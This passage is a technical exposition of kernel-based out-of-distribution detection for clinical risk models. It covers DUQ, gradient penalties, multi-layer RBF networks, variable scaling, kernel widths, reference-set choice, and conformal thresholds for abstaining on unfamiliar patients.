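A model can also avoid the default risk by giving each outcome its own kernel unit. If a patient resembles neither those who died nor those who survived, both units have low values. Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) applies this idea to deep neural networks. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues developed it in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) for images, where distances between raw pixels are a poor guide to what a picture shows.

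DUQ first passes the input through a feature extractor, a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers called features. Each class c has a matrix that transforms the features into n numbers and a centroid, a stored point that represents the class. The kernel value for the class is

K_c = exp(−D_c/2σ²)

where D_c is the average, over the n numbers, of the squared difference between the transformed features and the centroid. The predicted class is the one with the largest K_c, and that largest value is also the measure of certainty. It is therefore a maximum kernel activation with class centroids as the reference points. Because each class has its own matrix, the ranking does not generally match nearest-neighbour distance in a single feature space.

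Training treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. For a patient who died, the loss is −log K for "dies" plus −log(1 − K) for "survives". If the two kernel values are 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.11 + 0.22 = 0.33. The first term pulls the patient's features towards the correct centroid, and the second pushes them away from the other.

In earlier attempts to put RBF units on top of deep networks, including one in 1998, training got hardly any signal about which way to move features that were far from a centroid, because the kernel is almost flat there. The centroids were also unstable. The logarithm in DUQ's loss deals with the flatness, because −log K_c equals D_c/2σ², which keeps rising with distance. To stabilise the centroids, DUQ computes each one as a moving average of the transformed features of its class. Each new batch of training examples typically has a weight of 0.1% to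 1%, so a centroid reflects hundreds of batches. A penalty on large network weights stops the centroids from drifting outwards without limit.

This version of the measure also reflects ambiguity, unlike s(x) computed on a patient's own variables. For a large group of indistinguishable patients, half of whom died, the loss is smallest when K is 0.5 for both outcomes, so the maximum is 0.5 however many such patients the training data contain. For a group with a 12% death rate, the best values are 0.12 for death and 0.88 for survival, so the maximum is 0.88. A threshold of 0.6 would reject the first group and accept the second, although both are equally familiar.

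Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that DUQ has no formal way to separate uncertainty about ambiguous cases from uncertainty about unfamiliar ones. This may be acceptable for an image classifier, since both are reasons to distrust a label. In a risk model, however, requiring a high maximum activation would withhold accurate scores from patients whose risk is near 50%. The sum of the two outcomes' kernel values might be a better check, because it should be close to 1 for familiar patients, including those near 50%, and close to 0 for a patient who resembles neither outcome group.

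### Feature collapse and the gradient penalty

A kernel on learned features can compare inputs only on the information the feature extractor keeps. The extractor is trained to separate outcomes, which it can do while discarding everything else. The network can therefore map an unfamiliar input to the same features as familiar ones, a failure called feature collapse. The kernel value is then high, and no threshold on it can distinguish the unfamiliar input from the familiar ones.

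van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrate this with two variables, both with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, where the outcome depends only on whether the first is positive. The best possible classifier ignores the second variable. Given an input of (1, 1000), it sees an ordinary case, although the second value is a thousand standard deviations from the average. In a risk model, the second variable might be a sodium level that did not help to predict death in the training population. Whether the check should react to such a variable is a question about which variables belong in the comparison.

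DUQ counters collapse with a gradient penalty. During training, the program measures how steeply the sum of the kernel values changes as the input changes. If G is the squared length of that gradient, the penalty is

λ·(G − 1)²

where λ sets its strength. It is two-sided, because it grows when the output reacts too strongly to the input (G above 1) and when it reacts too weakly (G below 1). A one-sided penalty, λ·max(0, G − 1), discourages only strong reactions. A network that gave the same output for every input would have G = 0 and would incur no one-sided penalty at all, despite having collapsed completely.

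In a test on two crescent-shaped groups of points, the one-sided penalty left areas of high certainty far from the data, much as training without a penalty did. The two-sided penalty confined certainty to the crescents.

The two-sided penalty does not guarantee protection either. If the output changes at exactly the target rate with age and not at all with creatinine, then G = 1 and the penalty is zero, but the model cannot detect any error in creatinine. Van Amersfoort and colleagues recognise this gap, call their explanation of the penalty speculative, and rely on their experiments to justify it.

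### What DUQ achieved on images

The two main tests date from 2020 and used only images. In one, the researchers trained the network on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and tested whether it could separate new clothing pictures from the handwritten digits of MNIST. In the other, they trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested whether it could separate such photographs from the house numbers in SVHN. The table gives the AUROC for each test.

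| Method | Clothing against digits | Photographs against house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| DUQ with gradient penalty | 0.955 | 0.927 |
| DUQ without gradient penalty | 0.948 | 0.861 |
| One ordinary network | 0.843 | 0.906 |
| Ensemble of five ordinary networks | 0.861 | 0.933 |

On the clothing pictures, DUQ clearly beat the ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. The penalty made little difference there, and stronger penalties lowered the AUROC to about 0.93. A likelihood-ratio method based on generative models, which learn the distribution of the images, did better than DUQ, with an AUROC of 0.994.

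On the house-number test, DUQ without the penalty did worse than one ordinary network whose certainty came from its predicted probabilities. The kernel layer alone therefore gave no advantage, and the improvement from 0.861 to 0.927 with the penalty came from preserving information in the features. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that because the photographs within each class vary so much, training strongly pushes the network to give them similar features. This would also be a concern for a clinical model, because the class "survived" includes patients with very little else in common.

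The penalty reduced classification accuracy on the photographs from 94.2% to 93.2%. It also made training almost as slow as training an ensemble of five networks, although DUQ scored new images about four times faster than the ensemble.

Most of the familiar photographs had kernel values close to 1, while the house numbers were spread fairly evenly over the range. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore have accepted about half of the house numbers, despite the high AUROC. These are far-OOD comparisons, where a person could tell the two sets apart at a glance, so they provide little evidence about patients who differ slightly from a training population.

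### Several layers of kernel units

DUQ has a single kernel layer on top of ordinary network layers, which can still collapse. *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* replaces several of those ordinary layers with kernel units. Stacking kernel units creates a new problem similar to the default risk.

An input far from every centre in the first layer produces an output close to zero. Training can therefore leave one class with no centres near it, because a later layer can identify that class's near-zero outputs with a centre placed at zero. The network then classifies familiar cases correctly, but it also assigns unfamiliar inputs to the omitted class with high confidence, because they produce outputs near zero too. In a mortality model, that class could be the survivors, and the centenarian would then get a confident prediction of survival.

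Using the maximum kernel activation as a gate between layers prevents a kernel centred at zero from turning an unfamiliar input into a confident prediction. Each layer multiplies its kernel values by the largest gated activation in the previous layer, increased by about 5% and capped at 1. If the largest activation in the first layer is 0.97, the factor for the second is 1, and the second layer's kernel values are unchanged. If it is 0.01, the factor is about 0.01, and the kernel values in every later layer stay close to zero.

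In early experiments, training made at least one unit in each layer so wide that it responded to almost everything, which made the gate ineffective. The researchers therefore reduced the output of any unit that became wider than it had been at the start. A single very broad reference point would make a simple threshold on s(x) ineffective in the same way. The gate also limits the depth of the network, because repeated multiplication by numbers below 1 weakens the training signal.

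For the main tests, the researchers put these layers on top of large pretrained image models, which they left unchanged. With features from one of these models, DINOv2, and CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, the kernel network reached an AUROC of 0.960 on near-OOD images and 0.976 on far-OOD images. An ordinary classifier on the same features, using its highest predicted probability as the measure of certainty, reached 0.867 and 0.903. The kernel network beat this baseline in every comparison, including those with much larger sets of familiar images.

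Simpler distance methods often did at least as well on the same features. A relative Mahalanobis distance scored 0.983 and 0.992 in the CIFAR-10 tests. On near-OOD images for ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, it scored 0.838, compared with 0.788 for the kernel network. The choice of features also had a large effect. With features from an older network trained only to classify images, the kernel network's near-OOD score on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.960 to 0.889.

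The researchers hypothesize that general-purpose image models suffer less from feature collapse because their training does not reward discarding everything unrelated to a fixed set of labels. Another result fits this hypothesis: as they added layers on top of the fixed features, detection got worse with ordinary ReLU layers and slightly better with kernel layers.

These results favour keeping a clinical risk model's familiarity check separate from its outcome model. A check on the original variables, or on features learned without the outcome, can still detect a difference that the risk model has discarded.

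### A baseline stuck at chance

*Beyond a Single Signal* (Ray, 2026) shows how badly the measure can perform when poorly implemented. Ray tested SPECTRE-G2, a detector that combines several signals, against twelve other methods. One of these, labelled DUQ, takes the maximum RBF activation over class centroids in the features of a small neural network. Ray describes a fixed kernel width but mentions no gradient penalty.

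The four datasets contained twelve kinds of anomaly in total. On nine of these, covering images, a simulated grid world and artificial data, the baseline's AUROC was exactly 0.5000 in all five training runs. A poor detector's AUROC would vary slightly around 0.5, so this result suggests that the baseline gave every case the same score and could not rank them.

Rounding to zero is a likely cause. Ray's formula adds up the squared differences across the features, while the original DUQ averages them. The original DUQ used a kernel width of 0.1 for images. At that width, with 128 features, a typical difference of only 0.13 per feature puts a case more than 14 widths from the centroid, far enough for the kernel value to round to zero. With averaging, the same differences give a kernel value of 0.43.

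When a new type of object appeared in the grid world, a Mahalanobis distance detected it with an AUROC of 0.98, while the RBF baseline remained at 0.5. The data therefore did contain information about distance, and the RBF result is only weak evidence against the maximum kernel activation in general. It is still a good reason to check the spread of s(x) among familiar patients before using the score, since identical zeros would reveal the fault.

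The remaining three anomalies involved Adult, a set of American census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. These are tabular data, like most clinical variables, but they are not medical. The baseline scored between 0.50 and 0.51, and the best method reached only 0.53.

For two of the three anomalies, Ray changed people's recorded incomes and left their other characteristics unchanged. A detector that examines only those other characteristics could not be expected to detect the change. The clinical equivalent is a new treatment that halves the death rate among patients who otherwise look the same as before. Every patient would have a high s(x), but the model would overestimate their risk. An abstention rule therefore cannot replace regular checks of predicted risks against actual outcomes.

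### Whether medical prototype models can abstain

Medical imaging researchers have built many models that compare a new case with stored examples, usually called prototypes. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Prototype Learning*, reviewed 486 such studies up to November 2026 and examined 101 of them in detail. Only four of the 101 used models that explicitly detect or reject unknown inputs. The other models may compute low similarities for an unfamiliar image, but they still return an answer.

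Two of the four studies come close to a rule based on s(x). They store several prototypes for each known class, which helps them avoid rejecting valid but less typical cases, and reject images that are far from all of them. A third study detects unfamiliar microscope slides by comparing them with learned tissue patterns. The fourth grades the narrowing of a heart valve from ultrasound videos and can abstain when the grade is uncertain, which could reflect ambiguity as well as distance.

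Of the 101 models, 98 represent each prototype as a single point with no measure of spread. Le and colleagues point out that the distance to such a point does not show how much the class normally varies around it.

Some recent models try to handle unfamiliar images by building prototypes from the test image itself. This can hide the fact that an image is unfamiliar, because abnormal tissue may become part of the model's prototypes of normal tissue. A familiarity check for patients has the same weakness if the hospital adds each new patient to the reference set before scoring them, since every patient would then match their own record perfectly.

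The survey covers imaging and excludes studies that use only tabular records, so its count does not include risk scores such as GRACE. The survey also leaves out nearest-neighbour checks added to a finished model. Le and colleagues consider it an open question whether imaging models that explain their predictions through prototypes can abstain on unfamiliar cases without worsening their explanations. Only one of the four models that reject inputs also shows the user which parts of an image matched a prototype. To settle the question, Le and colleagues call for tests that change the scanner, hospital or disease in a controlled way and measure how the error rate among accepted cases changes as the model abstains more often.

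## Choosing the variables, the kernel width and the reference patients

Whether a new patient resembles a stored one depends on which variables the program compares. If it compares only age and creatinine, a 65-year-old with a normal creatinine has many close matches, even with a sodium of 110 mmol/l, which is low enough to cause seizures. Adding sodium to the comparison may leave no close matches. Scaling, the kernel width and the choice of reference patients can change the answer just as much.

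### Scaling and skewed laboratory values

Standardising gives one standard deviation the same weight in every variable, but the size of a standard deviation depends on the scale. Most people have a creatinine near 1 mg/dl and a few have values several times higher, so the running example uses the logarithm of creatinine. If that logarithm follows a normal distribution, the same patients have an average of 1.08 mg/dl and a standard deviation of 0.45 mg/dl on the original scale. The table shows how many standard deviations three values lie from the average on each scale.

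| Creatinine (mg/dl) | Log scale | Original scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −4.0 | −2.0 |
| 3.3 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| 97 (typing error) | 11.4 | 213 |

The 90-year-old with a creatinine of 0.2 is fairly ordinary on the original scale, but taking the logarithm makes this patient stand out. It also makes high values less extreme, though the typing error is still far from every other patient.

The original scale is also more sensitive to outliers. A single creatinine record of 97 mg/dl among 10,000 training patients raises the standard deviation from 0.45 to 1.06, which shrinks every other standardized difference in creatinine by more than half. On the log scale, the same record raises the standard deviation only from 0.400 to 0.403.

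Sorting values into ranges removes the influence of extreme values, which is a drawback for this purpose. Karolczak and Stefanowski do this in *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data* so that clinicians can read a prototype as "high glucose" rather than a number. The highest range has no upper limit, so a creatinine of 97 would fall into the same range as a genuine case of kidney failure, much as it does in the GRACE points table.

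Repeated measurements can also get too much weight. Azizmalayeri and colleagues summarised each series of intensive care measurements with six statistics over seven time windows. Heart rate can then fill 42 columns and age only one, so an ordinary Euclidean distance would give heart rate 42 times the weight of age.

### Categories and the clinical kernel

Standardising works badly for categorical variables. If half of the patients have diabetes, a patient with it and one without it differ by 2 standard deviations, which adds 4 to the squared distance. If only 1% have a certain diagnosis, the difference is about 10 standard deviations, which adds 101. Patients with rare diagnoses therefore look extremely unfamiliar unless a reference patient has the same diagnosis.

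Daemen, Timmerman and colleagues (2012), in *Improved modeling of clinical data with kernel methods*, designed a kernel for records that mix numbers and categories. It computes a similarity for each variable and takes the average:

- For a continuous variable, or a graded one such as tumour stage, the similarity is 1 − |difference| / range.
- For a category without an order, it is 1 if the two patients match and 0 if they do not.

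The range is the highest value minus the lowest, taken either from the training data or from clinical knowledge. Daemen and colleagues give an example of three cancer patients from a population aged 20 to 100. The first is 23, with a tumour of the lowest grade and no spread. The second is 26, with a grade 3 tumour, metastases and the widest spread to the lymph nodes. The third is 54, with a grade 4 tumour, metastases and some spread to the lymph nodes.

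| Variable | First and second | First and third | Second and third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Tumour size (grades 1 to 4) | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Lymph nodes (grades 0 to 2) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Metastases (yes or no) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.70 |

The second and third patients are the most alike, although their ages differ by 28 years. Age would have dominated a dot product of the unscaled values.

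The clinical kernel raised the c statistic for the outcome by about 0.02 on average on three of four gynaecological datasets, and by 0.12 on the other. *On the use of a clinical kernel in survival analysis* (Van Belle, Pelckmans and colleagues, 2010) found that the clinical kernel performed about as well as a Gaussian kernel on six survival datasets, without a width to tune. Both papers measured prediction, and neither tested whether the kernel could detect unfamiliar patients.

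The kernel described by Daemen and colleagues can serve as a bounded kernel, with the distance between two patients measured by dividing their difference in each variable by that variable's range and averaging the results. Daemen and colleagues say the variables have equal influence, but only their maximum influence is equal. Two random patients differ by an average of 0.5 in a yes-or-no variable that splits the population evenly, but by only 0.14 in a bell-shaped variable whose range spans eight standard deviations. Sex would therefore typically count over three times as much as blood pressure.

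Values outside the training range matter most for a familiarity check. Suppose a patient matches a reference patient on seven of eight variables, but someone has typed a creatinine of 1.1 as 97, and the training range is 0.3 to 10. The creatinine similarity is −8.9 and the average is −0.24, which reveals the problem. If the software replaces negative similarities with 0, the average is 0.88 and the error is easy to miss. The documentation of scikit-survival's *sksurv.kernels.clinical_kernel* describes values between 0 and 1, so its users should check how it handles values outside the range.

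### Missing measurements

Computing the kernel requires a value for every variable, but hospital records have many gaps. The simplest fix is to fill each gap with the training average, which makes a patient with few measurements look typical. For standardised variables, the squared difference between two random patients averages 2, because each patient contributes a variance of 1. If one of the two values is a filled-in average, only the other patient varies and the squared difference averages 1. With 50 variables, a fully measured patient has an average squared distance of 100 from the reference patients. A patient with only 10 measurements has an average of 60, or 20 if the reference patients have the same gaps. A patient who has just arrived by ambulance, with almost no measurements, could therefore easily get the highest s(x) of any patient that day.

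Replacing a missing value with the variable's average can also make a real patient look unusual. Dietterich and Zemicheal (2018), in *Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Missing Values*, give an example with two strongly correlated variables. One case has a value of −3.2 on the first variable and is missing the second. Filling in the second variable's average, −1.2, places the case in an almost empty region, while filling in the most likely value given the −3.2, which is −2.3, places it in the middle of similar cases. The same would happen to a severely anaemic patient with no recorded haematocrit if the program filled in the average, because haemoglobin and haematocrit nearly always fall together.

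Dietterich and Zemicheal tested several ways of handling missing values with three anomaly detectors, on artificial data and on benchmarks built from 13 non-clinical datasets. Predicting each missing value from the measured ones generally worked better than filling in the average. But they deleted values at random, and doctors choose which tests to order, so a missing lactate often means that nobody suspected shock.

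Predicting missing values also has a weakness that no experiment on familiar cases would reveal. It fills each gap with the most plausible value for someone from the training population, so it treats the patient as familiar before the check begins. If a patient's unusual feature is an unmeasured potassium level, the program will fill in a normal one.

Comparing patients only on the variables they share avoids filling in missing values, but distances based on different numbers of variables aren't directly comparable. The average squared distance is 20 with ten variables and 100 with fifty. Dividing by the number of variables makes the averages equal, but distances based on ten variables still vary more than those based on fifty. Dietterich and Zemicheal face the same problem with probability densities and suggest comparing tail probabilities instead. For s(x), that would mean computing it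 for familiar patients on the same ten variables as the new patient, then finding the share who score lower than the new patient.

Diagnosis codes are harder still, because the record doesn't show which ones are missing. Han, Nassar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Imputation of Unknown Missingness in Sparse Electronic Health Records* that a missing code can mean that the patient has no such diagnosis or that another provider made the diagnosis and never shared it. A program that reads every missing code as "no" will match a patient with an incomplete history to healthy people.

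A designer can instead make missingness a variable. Azizmalayeri and colleagues included the number of times staff had measured each quantity, so a detector could pick up unusually sparse monitoring, but it could also react to a hospital that orders fewer tests. They removed patients with missing values, and Daemen and colleagues excluded incomplete records, so neither study shows how a detector performs when values are missing.

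### Variables that do not affect the outcome

Van Amersfoort and colleagues discuss an input that is extreme only on a variable that does not affect the outcome. They say the extreme value is worth noticing if the variable is a medical measurement, but should be ignored if it is the temperature on the surface of a distant planet. The training data look the same in both cases, so analysing them cannot settle whether to reject the patient.

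The case for rejection is strongest when the variable seemed irrelevant only because it hardly varied. Sodium might not predict death among patients with values between 135 and 145 mmol/l, but a patient with a value of 110 could die of it. Data from the narrow range provide no evidence about the effect of such a low value. An extreme value may also mean that records were mixed up, in which case the other values may belong to someone else.

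But every extra variable adds ordinary variation that has nothing to do with risk. A familiarity check that included height, postcode and day of admission would reject some patients just for being tall, and it would make the differences that matter harder to detect. It is reasonable to include a variable if an extreme value would make a clinician want to reconsider the risk score. This criterion includes sodium but probably excludes the day of admission. The check should therefore often include more variables than the risk model does, but far fewer than the hospital records.

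### Kernel width and the number of variables

A shared width can determine whether a threshold of 0.5 rejects everyone or no one, although it does not affect the ranking of patients. In a risk model built from kernel units, the width also affects the predictions.

One approach is to choose the width that gives the most accurate predictions. Van Amersfoort and colleagues chose DUQ's width of 0.1 this way, though they acknowledge that it might not be the best width for detecting unfamiliar images. In their test with two crescents of points, changing the width did not affect accuracy, but certainty followed the data only with widths between 0.05 and 0.5. Accuracy is a poor guide to the width because it is measured on familiar cases, and the width matters most for cases far from those.

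The median-distance rule sets the kernel width σ without using outcomes. *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic* (Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa, 2017) defines it as σ = √(H/2), where H is the median squared distance between pairs of training cases, and notes that some researchers use √H. The rule avoids a σ so small that every pair of different patients has a kernel value near 0, or so large that every pair has a value near 1. When outcomes are available, modellers often start from this width and test successive doublings and halvings of it.

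The number of variables strongly affects the maximum activation. For 50 independent standardised variables, the mean squared distance between two patients is 100. With σ = 1, a pair at that distance has a kernel value of exp(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²². *ProximalFM* (2026) describes the same failure in a method for estimating causal effects, where a fixed width of 1 removed all the information in the variables the kernel compared.

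The median rule prevents this. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015) shows that the typical squared distance is about twice the sum of the variances, which gives H ≈ 100 and σ² ≈ 50 here. The simulations in *Generalized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2020) are consistent with this, with widths of about 10 for 100 variables and 14 for 200, so σ² is roughly the number of variables. With σ² = 50, the pair's kernel value is 0.37 instead of 2 × 10⁻²².

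This width also makes single abnormal values hard to detect. If a patient matches a reference patient except for one value that is 5 standard deviations away, the squared distance is 25 regardless of the number of variables, but σ² grows with that number.

| Number of variables | σ² | Kernel value with one difference of 5 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.002 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.78 |
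| 200 | 200 | 0.94 |

With 50 variables, most familiar patients have an s below 0.78. If the variables are independent and normally distributed and there are 10,000 reference patients, a typical familiar patient's nearest match is at a squared distance of about 46, which gives an s of 0.63. No choice of σ can reverse this order, because 0.78 corresponds to a squared distance of 25, which is less than 46.

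Few patients have an exact match on 49 variables, so a more realistic case is a patient who is typical except for one value 3 standard deviations from the mean. With independent normal variables, the distance to the nearest reference patient depends mainly on the patient's squared distance from the average, summed over all variables. With two variables, this patient's total is about 10, and fewer than 1% of familiar patients are that far out. With 50 variables, the total is about 58, and a fifth of familiar patients are at least that far out, so a threshold that rejects this patient would also reject that fifth. Using many variables therefore makes near-OOD patients harder to detect, because they by definition differ only slightly, and often in only a few variables. The clinical kernel has the same weakness. With 50 continuous variables that each span eight standard deviations, two patients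 who differ only by 5 standard deviations in one variable still have a similarity of 0.99, while a typical pair has 0.86.

Using about fifty variables is realistic. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021) selected 56 of the 5,269 variables in a Dutch intensive care dataset.

Adding more patients would hardly help. *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ghosal, Sun and Li, 2023) analyses how well the distance to the k-th nearest case estimates the density of the training data. One part of the error is proportional to (k/N)^(1/m), where N is the number of cases and m the number of variables. For k = 1, 10,000 patients and 50 variables, this quantity is 0.83, and halving it would take about 10¹⁹ patients.

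Real variables are correlated, so patients vary in fewer independent ways than there are columns, and the calculation for independent variables is close to a worst case. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022), a study of images, found that nearest-neighbour distances in large sets of learned features still separated familiar from unfamiliar content. It also reports that reducing the number of features helped greatly with one type of network, while another worked best with all its features.

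Ghosal and colleagues instead train an image classifier to use only the most relevant features for each class, and measure distance using only those features. They tested this with CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. The share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted fell from 47% to 31%. But the method selects features for how well they predict the class, so if applied to patients it could discard sodium.

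A simpler precaution is to combine s(x) with a separate limit on each variable. The limits detect a single extreme value among many ordinary ones, which s(x) misses, while s(x) is still needed to detect odd combinations of ordinary values. The program could also compute s(x) separately for small groups of related variables, such as kidney function or blood pressure, and use the lowest result. However, each added check causes false rejections of its own.

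### Widths that vary

A single width may suit nobody if some patients belong to a dense group and others to a sparse one. Setting each reference patient's width from the distance to its neighbours allows for this, but it gives the largest widths to the most isolated records, including errors. Suppose the training data in the two-variable example include the 67-year-old whose creatinine someone typed as 97. The nearest of the three other reference patients is 10.6 away, so this record's width is 10.6. The centenarian is 9.1 from the faulty record, so the centenarian's s rises from 0.0005 to 0.69. An upper limit on the widths would prevent this.

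The width can also adapt to the new patient. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) predict outcomes as weighted averages over training cases. In one version, the k nearest cases each get a kernel value of 1 and the rest get 0. This works for prediction but can't test whether a patient is familiar, because every patient has k nearest cases, however far away they are, so the maximum is always 1.

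### Which patients to store

The reference set can contain every training record or a smaller selection. The table compares the main options for 10,000 training patients with 50 variables each.

| Reference set | Memory | Privacy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 2 MB | Contains every patient's values | Complete |
| Support vectors | Up to 2 MB | Contains the values of some patients | Poor among patients far from the boundary between outcomes |
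| 100 cluster centres | 20 kB | Mostly averages, but a cluster of one is a patient's record | Can miss small groups |
| 100 learned prototypes | 20 kB | Depends on whether they copy real patients | Follows whatever helps prediction |

Memory is rarely a good reason to discard records from tables of this size, since even a million patients would need only 200 MB. It can be a good reason with images and long time series, which take more memory per patient.

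Privacy is a stronger reason, because a hospital that runs the check needs a copy of the reference set. Removing names may not be enough, since 50 clinical values can identify a person. Keeping the set on a remote server helps only partly, because anyone who knows a person's values can submit them, and a result of exactly 1 suggests that the person was in the training data. Learned prototypes can have the same problem. Karolczak and Stefanowski, for example, replace theirs with parts of real patient records at the end of training so that clinicians can inspect genuine cases.

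A cluster centre can fall between distinct groups, such as the children's and geriatric wards in the earlier example, and the check would then accept middle-aged patients even though the training data contained none. Using real patients as centres avoids this. *Deep Kernel Aalen-Johansen Estimator* (Shen and Chen, 2025) uses this approach in a model of survival times. The program goes through the training patients one by one. A patient within a distance ε of an existing centre joins its cluster, and any other patient becomes a new centre. The result depends on the order of the patients, but every training patient ends up within ε of a centre.

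Shen and Chen use the clusters for prediction, but the guarantee is also useful for abstention. If the model accepts anyone within a distance R of a centre, it accepts everyone within R − ε of any training patient, because each training patient is within ε of a centre. It rejects anyone further than R from all training patients, because the centres are training patients. A designer can therefore choose ε to balance the size of the reference set against the width of the uncertain zone between R − ε and R.

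### Miscoded records and the k-th largest activation

If the reference set includes every record, it includes records with errors, and these raise s for new records with similar errors. The 67-year-old with a creatinine mistyped as 97 had an s of 5 × 10⁻²⁵ when the reference set contained three correct records. Suppose the set also contains a 70-year-old whose creatinine of 106 micromoles per litre someone entered in the mg/dl field. The two creatinine values are only 0.2 apart on the standardised log scale, and s rises to 0.93.

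The second-largest activation is still 5 × 10⁻²⁵. A rule based on the k-th largest activation accepts a patient only if at least k reference patients are close, so it tolerates up to k − 1 faulty records of the same kind. But confusion over units tends to recur. If it affects one record in 1,000, a reference set of 10,000 contains about ten such records, and k would have to be 11.

This protection also makes the test more likely to reject rare but genuine patients. Suppose one patient in 2,000 has a heart condition that sets them apart from everyone else. A random sample of 10,000 would contain five of them on average. The next such patient would be rejected if the sample contained fewer than k of them, and the chance of that is under 1% with k = 1, 4% with k = 2, 44% with k = 5 and about 99% with k = 11. Zadorozhny and colleagues likewise warn that a detector can wrongly flag small groups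 that belong to the training population. If an error appears ten times in the sample, any k large enough to guard against it will also reject patients from a genuine group of five.

Repeated entries and clustering in the reference set both affect how k works. The data of Zadorozhny and colleagues contain 58,142 daily records from 15,753 patients, or nearly four per patient, so the four largest activations could all come from one person's stay. The program should therefore count patients, not rows. Shen and Chen's procedure chooses centres that are always more than ε apart, so even in a crowded region the second-nearest centre may be far away, and a rule with k = 2 would reject ordinary patients. Counting the members of the nearest cluster works better. An isolated error becomes a centre with a single member, but so does an isolated genuine patient.

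Someone therefore has to look at the records. For each training patient, a program can compute the largest activation with any other training patient and list the patients with the lowest values. A clinician could then review the 100 most isolated of 10,000 records, correct the typing errors, and keep the rare patients with k = 1. Errors that recur will match each other and be missing from the list, so limits on each variable are still necessary.

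## Setting the threshold for abstention

Typical values of s(x) differ between models, so no fixed threshold suits them all. The designer instead chooses α, the highest acceptable false rejection rate, and conformal calibration sets the threshold τ from the values of s(x) among known familiar patients.

### The conformal threshold

The method needs a calibration set of n familiar patients whom the designer used neither for training nor as reference patients. It has five steps:

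1. Compute s(x) for every calibration patient.
2. Sort the n values from smallest to largest.
3. Calculate k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down.
4. Take the k-th smallest value as τ.
5. Abstain on any new patient whose s(x) is below τ.

For n = 999 and α = 0.05, k is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50. If the 50th smallest value is 0.41, the model scores a patient with s = 0.42 and abstains on one with s = 0.40.

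This keeps false rejections to 5% if the 999 patients and a new familiar patient are exchangeable, which means that every order in which the 1,000 could have arrived is equally likely. When all 1,000 values are sorted, the new patient's value is then equally likely to be in any place. The model abstains only if that value is one of the lowest 50, which has a chance of 50/1,000, or 5%. For any n the chance is k/(n + 1), which cannot exceed α because k is α(n + 1) rounded down. Ties can only lower the chance of abstaining, since a patient whose value equals τ still gets a score.

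The proof requires only that the program computes s(x) the same way for everyone. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) gives the general version as a lemma about quantiles, with no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Because k must be at least 1, a 5% limit requires at least 19 calibration patients and a 1% limit at least 99. With fewer patients, the model never abstains.

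The rule depends only on ranks, so changing a kernel or width that all reference patients share changes τ but not which patients the model rejects. The exception is when a very narrow kernel makes s round to zero for 50 or more of the 999 calibration patients. τ is then zero, and the model never abstains because s cannot be lower.

The same calculation gives a number that is easier to read than s(x). Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call it the conformal p-value and treat it as a test of whether a new case is an outlier. For s(x), it is

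p = (1 + number of calibration patients with a value of s(x) or lower) / (n + 1)

Abstaining when p ≤ α gives the same decisions as abstaining when s is below τ, but p is easier for a clinician to interpret. A p of 0.03 means that only about 3% of familiar patients resemble the training data as little as this patient does, whereas an s of 0.38 can't be interpreted without the kernel width.

### Keeping calibration patients out of the reference set

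A patient in both the calibration and reference sets would match their own record exactly and get s = 1. If all 999 calibration patients were also reference patients, the 50th smallest value of s would be 1, and the model would abstain on anyone whose record did not exactly match a reference patient's.

Cluster centres and learned prototypes cause a milder form of the same error. The training patients determine where the centres lie, so they tend to be closer to the centres than new patients are. Angelopoulos and colleagues make the general point that a model usually fits its own training cases better than new ones, so a threshold based on training cases is too strict. Patients whose data helped to train a feature extractor are unsuitable for setting the threshold for the same reason.

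Setting patients aside leaves fewer for training, which is a problem when the dataset is small. A variant called full conformal prediction avoids the split. Applied to s(x), it pools the new patient with all N training patients and computes each member's largest kernel value with any other member. The model abstains if the new patient's value is among the lowest ⌊α(N + 1)⌋ in the pool. Every member's value is computed the same way, so the proof still holds. The program can store the training patients' values in advance and only has to check whether the new patient raises any of them.

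### Variation between calibration sets

The 5% false rejection rate is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn. A hospital has only one, and its actual rate may be higher or lower. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) show in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that this rate follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution if s(x) has no ties. The table shows the range that contains 95% of these rates for α = 0.05.

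| Calibration patients | k | False rejection rate for 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 5 | 1.7% to 10.0% |
| 999 | 50 | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| 9,999 | 500 | 4.6% to 5.4% |

*Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) criticises detectors that guarantee a false rejection rate only on average across calibration sets. A lower threshold can give a stronger guarantee. With 999 calibration patients, a designer who wants 95% confidence that the rate is at most 5% can use the 39th smallest value instead of the 50th. This lowers the average false rejection rate to 3.9%, but the model misses somewhat more unfamiliar patients. Bates and colleagues also derive corrections that hold for every threshold at once. With 1,000 calibration patients and 90% confidence, one of them raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038.

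### No guarantee about detection

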